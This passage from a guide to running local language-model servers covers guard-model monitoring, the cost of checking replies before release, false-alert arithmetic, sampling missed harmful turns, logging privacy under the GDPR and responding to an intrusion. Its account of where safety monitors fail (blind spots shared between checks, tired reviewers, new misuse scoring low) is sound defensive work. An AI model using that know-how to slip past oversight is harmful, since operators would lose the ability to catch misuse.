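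*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a system that runs a lightweight check on every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that needs more computing power. The system used a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier it was compared with, and refused 0.05% of real traffic. It also reads replies together with the conversation, because the earlier system could miss harm that was visible only in context.

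Local owners can copy this design but shouldn't expect the same results, because Anthropic trained these classifiers for a narrow set of extreme dangers and has far more data and staff than they do.

Most guard models are also a poor fit for agents. Their categories cover subjects such as violence and weapons, but an agent's command to delete a folder is harmful only if the user wanted to keep the folder. A check on agents therefore has to use the user's instructions as well as the proposed action, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

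### Before a reply is released or afterwards

Checking a reply before releasing it can prevent harm, but it makes the user wait. At 50 tokens a second, a model takes ten seconds to write a 500-token reply. The user would normally start reading almost at once, but if the guard model needs the whole reply, the user sees nothing for those ten seconds, plus the time for the check.

*Qwen3Guard* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a version that checks each token as the main model produces it. It can stop a reply partway through, but the user may already have read the beginning. If the main model produces 50 tokens per second, holding back the latest 50 would give the check one second to flag a token before the user sees it.

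The delay from checking each turn matters less for an agent, which doesn't need to display its reply smoothly, but a one-second check on each of 2,000 steps adds 33 minutes. Checking only the risky tool requests would take much less time and still stop a dangerous command before the client runs it.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than speed. If the graphics card can't hold both the served model and the guard model, the server has to unload one and load the other for each check. On such a machine, a small guard model or one that runs on the main processor may be the only practical choice.

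| | Check before release | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Can it prevent harm? | Yes | No, but it can limit further harm |
| Delay for the user | Up to the whole reply | None |
| Cost of a false alarm | It interrupts someone's work | A person reads an extra message |
| Material available | The conversation so far | The whole conversation and its outcome |
| Best use | Irreversible actions and extreme dangers | Patterns over time and borderline cases |

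An owner with one graphics card could check risky actions immediately and run everything else through a guard model at night, when nobody is waiting. The owner would then learn of a fraudulent email the next morning, perhaps in time to warn the recipient.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose users send 100,000 turns a day, 100 of which are harmful. A check catches 90% of the harmful turns and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

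- 100 × 0.90 = 90 correct alerts
- 99,900 × 0.01 = 999 false alerts
- 90 / (90 + 999) = 90 / 1,089 ≈ 8%

Only about one alert in twelve correctly flags a harmful turn, even though the check sounds accurate. Harmless turns are 999 times as common as harmful ones, so even a small error rate on harmless turns produces most of the alerts.

Reading a day's 1,089 alerts at one minute each takes 18 hours, which is more than two working days. The next table compares this with other checks on the same traffic.

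| Check | Alerts a day | Share that are right | Reading time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,089 | 8% | 18 hours |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 190 | 47% | 3 hours |
| Catches 69%, wrongly flags 11%, as in Meta's test | 11,058 | 0.6% | 184 hours |
| The 1% check, followed by a stricter check | 131 | 62% | 2 hours |

In the last row, the stricter check keeps 90% of the correct alerts and 5% of the false ones. This cuts reading time by almost 90%, but the number of harmful turns that no person sees rises from 10 to 19. The time saved would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes, which is likely when they use similar models.

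Reducing false alarms usually saves more review time than catching slightly more harmful turns. If the check caught every harmful turn but still flagged 1% of harmless ones, the share of alerts that are correct would rise only from 8% to 9%.

The workload is much more manageable on a small server. A firm with 1,000 turns a day and one harmful turn would get about 11 alerts, which someone could read in a short break. Still, on average only one alert would point to a harmful turn, and the reader would need to stay attentive. In Anthropic's study, tired testers approved dangerous commands, which suggests that many readers would lose focus. The owner can measure how many harmful turns the reader misses by adding a few known examples to the queue.

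The monitoring system should group alerts by conversation so that one person can judge each conversation once. If the guard model reads the full history with every request, a harmful fifth message in a 60-turn conversation can trigger 56 alerts, one for each request that contains it.

### Estimating what the check missed

Reviewers who read only alerts miss the harmful turns that didn't raise one. To estimate how many they miss, they have to read a random sample of the 98,911 turns without alerts, ten of which are harmful in this example.

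A reader who examines a sample of 300 turns has only a 3% chance of finding any of the ten missed turns. Even if all 300 are clean, the rate of missed turns could still be as high as 1% by the approximation used for safety tests, or nearly 1,000 a day.

Reading 1,000 turns a day for 30 days would find about three harmful ones. That gives the right estimate of ten misses a day, but with so few cases the 95% range is about 2 to 29, so the check's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 98%. The reading would take 17 hours a day, nearly as long as reviewing the alerts.

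Reviewers can use the guard model's scores to find more missed harmful turns without reading more. Suppose eight of the ten harmful turns missed each day are among the 2,000 that scored just below the threshold. A reviewer who reads 250 of those finds about one harmful turn a day, and because the sample is one in eight, each one found represents eight in that group. If the 250 were drawn from all the unflagged turns, the reviewer would find one about every 40 days.

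This works only for near misses. A new kind of misuse may get a very low score because the guard model's training data contained nothing like it, so the owner still needs to review a small random sample of the rest. The sample is too small to estimate the rate of misuse precisely, but a single unexpected case can reveal a gap in the rules.

### When people choose a local model for privacy

Many people run a model themselves so that nobody else reads their prompts. If an employer stores every conversation, staff lose some of that privacy to someone they know, and they may mind this more than having a distant company check their prompts automatically.

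A content log also creates a new target, because an intruder who reaches the server could read months of past requests instead of only current ones, including passwords that coding agents found in files. LiteLLM's *Debugging* shows a debug mode that prints each forwarded request with most of the gateway's API key masked. The masking doesn't cover secrets that a user pasted into the message, so this mode is better for a short investigation than for permanent use.

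The amount of logging should depend on who uses the server. Someone working alone has little reason to store their own chats, though a record of their agent's actions is useful. In a shared office, the server can log metadata (the time, key, model and token counts) for everyone, while a guard model checks messages in memory and saves only the conversations it flags. The office also has to save a random sample of unflagged messages for someone to read. Staff should know about this sampling, and the reviewer doesn't need to see their names.

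GitLab's *Logs for self-hosted models* describes a cautious default for one company product, which stores prompts and replies on the customer's own systems only after an administrator turns on logging. Other people can then ask the administrator about that decision, which is better than discovering the log later.

**Retention.** Owners should usually delete logged conversations sooner than metadata. Some of the intruders' markers that Rapid7 found in November dated from June, so an owner who deleted all logs after 30 days could no longer find out when the intruder arrived. Keeping conversations for 30 days and metadata for a year, for example, would preserve the address and time without keeping five months of private text. An owner with very sensitive documents might keep conversations for only a week.

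**Redaction.** A program can replace names, account numbers and keys with labels before it stores a message. OpenTelemetry allows the owner's software to change the content before storage. Automatic redaction misses unusual names and indirect descriptions, so a redacted log is still sensitive. Redaction can also remove evidence, since the label "[API key]" doesn't show which key to replace. Storing a keyed hash of the removed value, a code that only someone with a separate secret can reproduce, lets an investigator check that value against known keys.

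A firm can let someone manage the server without letting them read the conversations. It can require two people to open a content log together, and record each time they do. Kaspersky recommends protecting logs from tampering and deletion, which also limits what a dishonest administrator can hide.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to logs that contain personal data, though not to someone's purely private use at home. An employer needs a legal basis for the logging and has to tell staff what it records, why, and for how long. Consent is often a weak basis because staff may not feel free to refuse. The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for such logs, but the employer must collect only the data necessary for its purpose and delete that data when the purpose ends. People can also ask for a copy of their data, so the employer has to be able to find it. National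 law can add requirements, as in Germany, where a works council has a say in technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months once the relevant rules apply. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those rules. An office chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, but a firm that starts using it to sort job applications could need different logs.

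### Responding to a finding

The response depends on what the record shows. If an agent deleted the wrong files, the owner can stop it, save the transcript and restore a backup. If an unexplained model or connection suggests an intruder, the whole server is suspect. Cornelißen sets out an order for that case, to which a few details can be added:

1. **Isolate the server.** Disconnect it from the network, including any tunnel, and stop agents that use it. Leaving the machine switched on preserves programs that exist only in its memory. A hosting company's firewall can isolate a rented server without shutting it down.
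2. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the model list, the logs and, if possible, the disk before deleting anything. Logs from the gateway and firewall are especially valuable because an intruder on the model server may not have been able to change them.
3. **Replace credentials.** Cancel every password and key that was in the server's settings, environment variables or readable files, using a clean device. If the server was signed in to Ollama, revoke its key in the account settings and look for unfamiliar use.
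4. **Rebuild.** Deleting the strange model isn't enough, because an intruder may have left another way in. Install the system and models again from trusted sources, and don't copy the old configuration without checking it.
5. **Check connected systems.** Look for unusual activity in document stores, code repositories and cloud accounts that the server or its agents could reach.
6. **Report.** Tell the people responsible for data protection as soon as personal data may be involved, without waiting for the rebuild.

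Cancelling the old keys early stops the intruder from using them, but operators should issue new keys only after rebuilding the server, as the RAGFlow case showed.

A model server may hold few documents itself, so the systems connected to it matter. Cornelißen reports that 28% of the open Ollama servers in Rapid7's scan had embedding models, and that Rapid7 suspects many were connected to systems that search internal documents. An installed embedding model is weak evidence of such a connection, but the server's owner can check the setup.

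Under Article 33 of the GDPR, an organisation generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it also has to tell the people affected. The organisation can submit an incomplete report first and add details later.

The precision of that report depends on the logs. Gateway logs may let a firm establish that an intruder sent 40 requests on one night and never reached the document store, when it might otherwise have to assume that the intruder read everything the server could reach.
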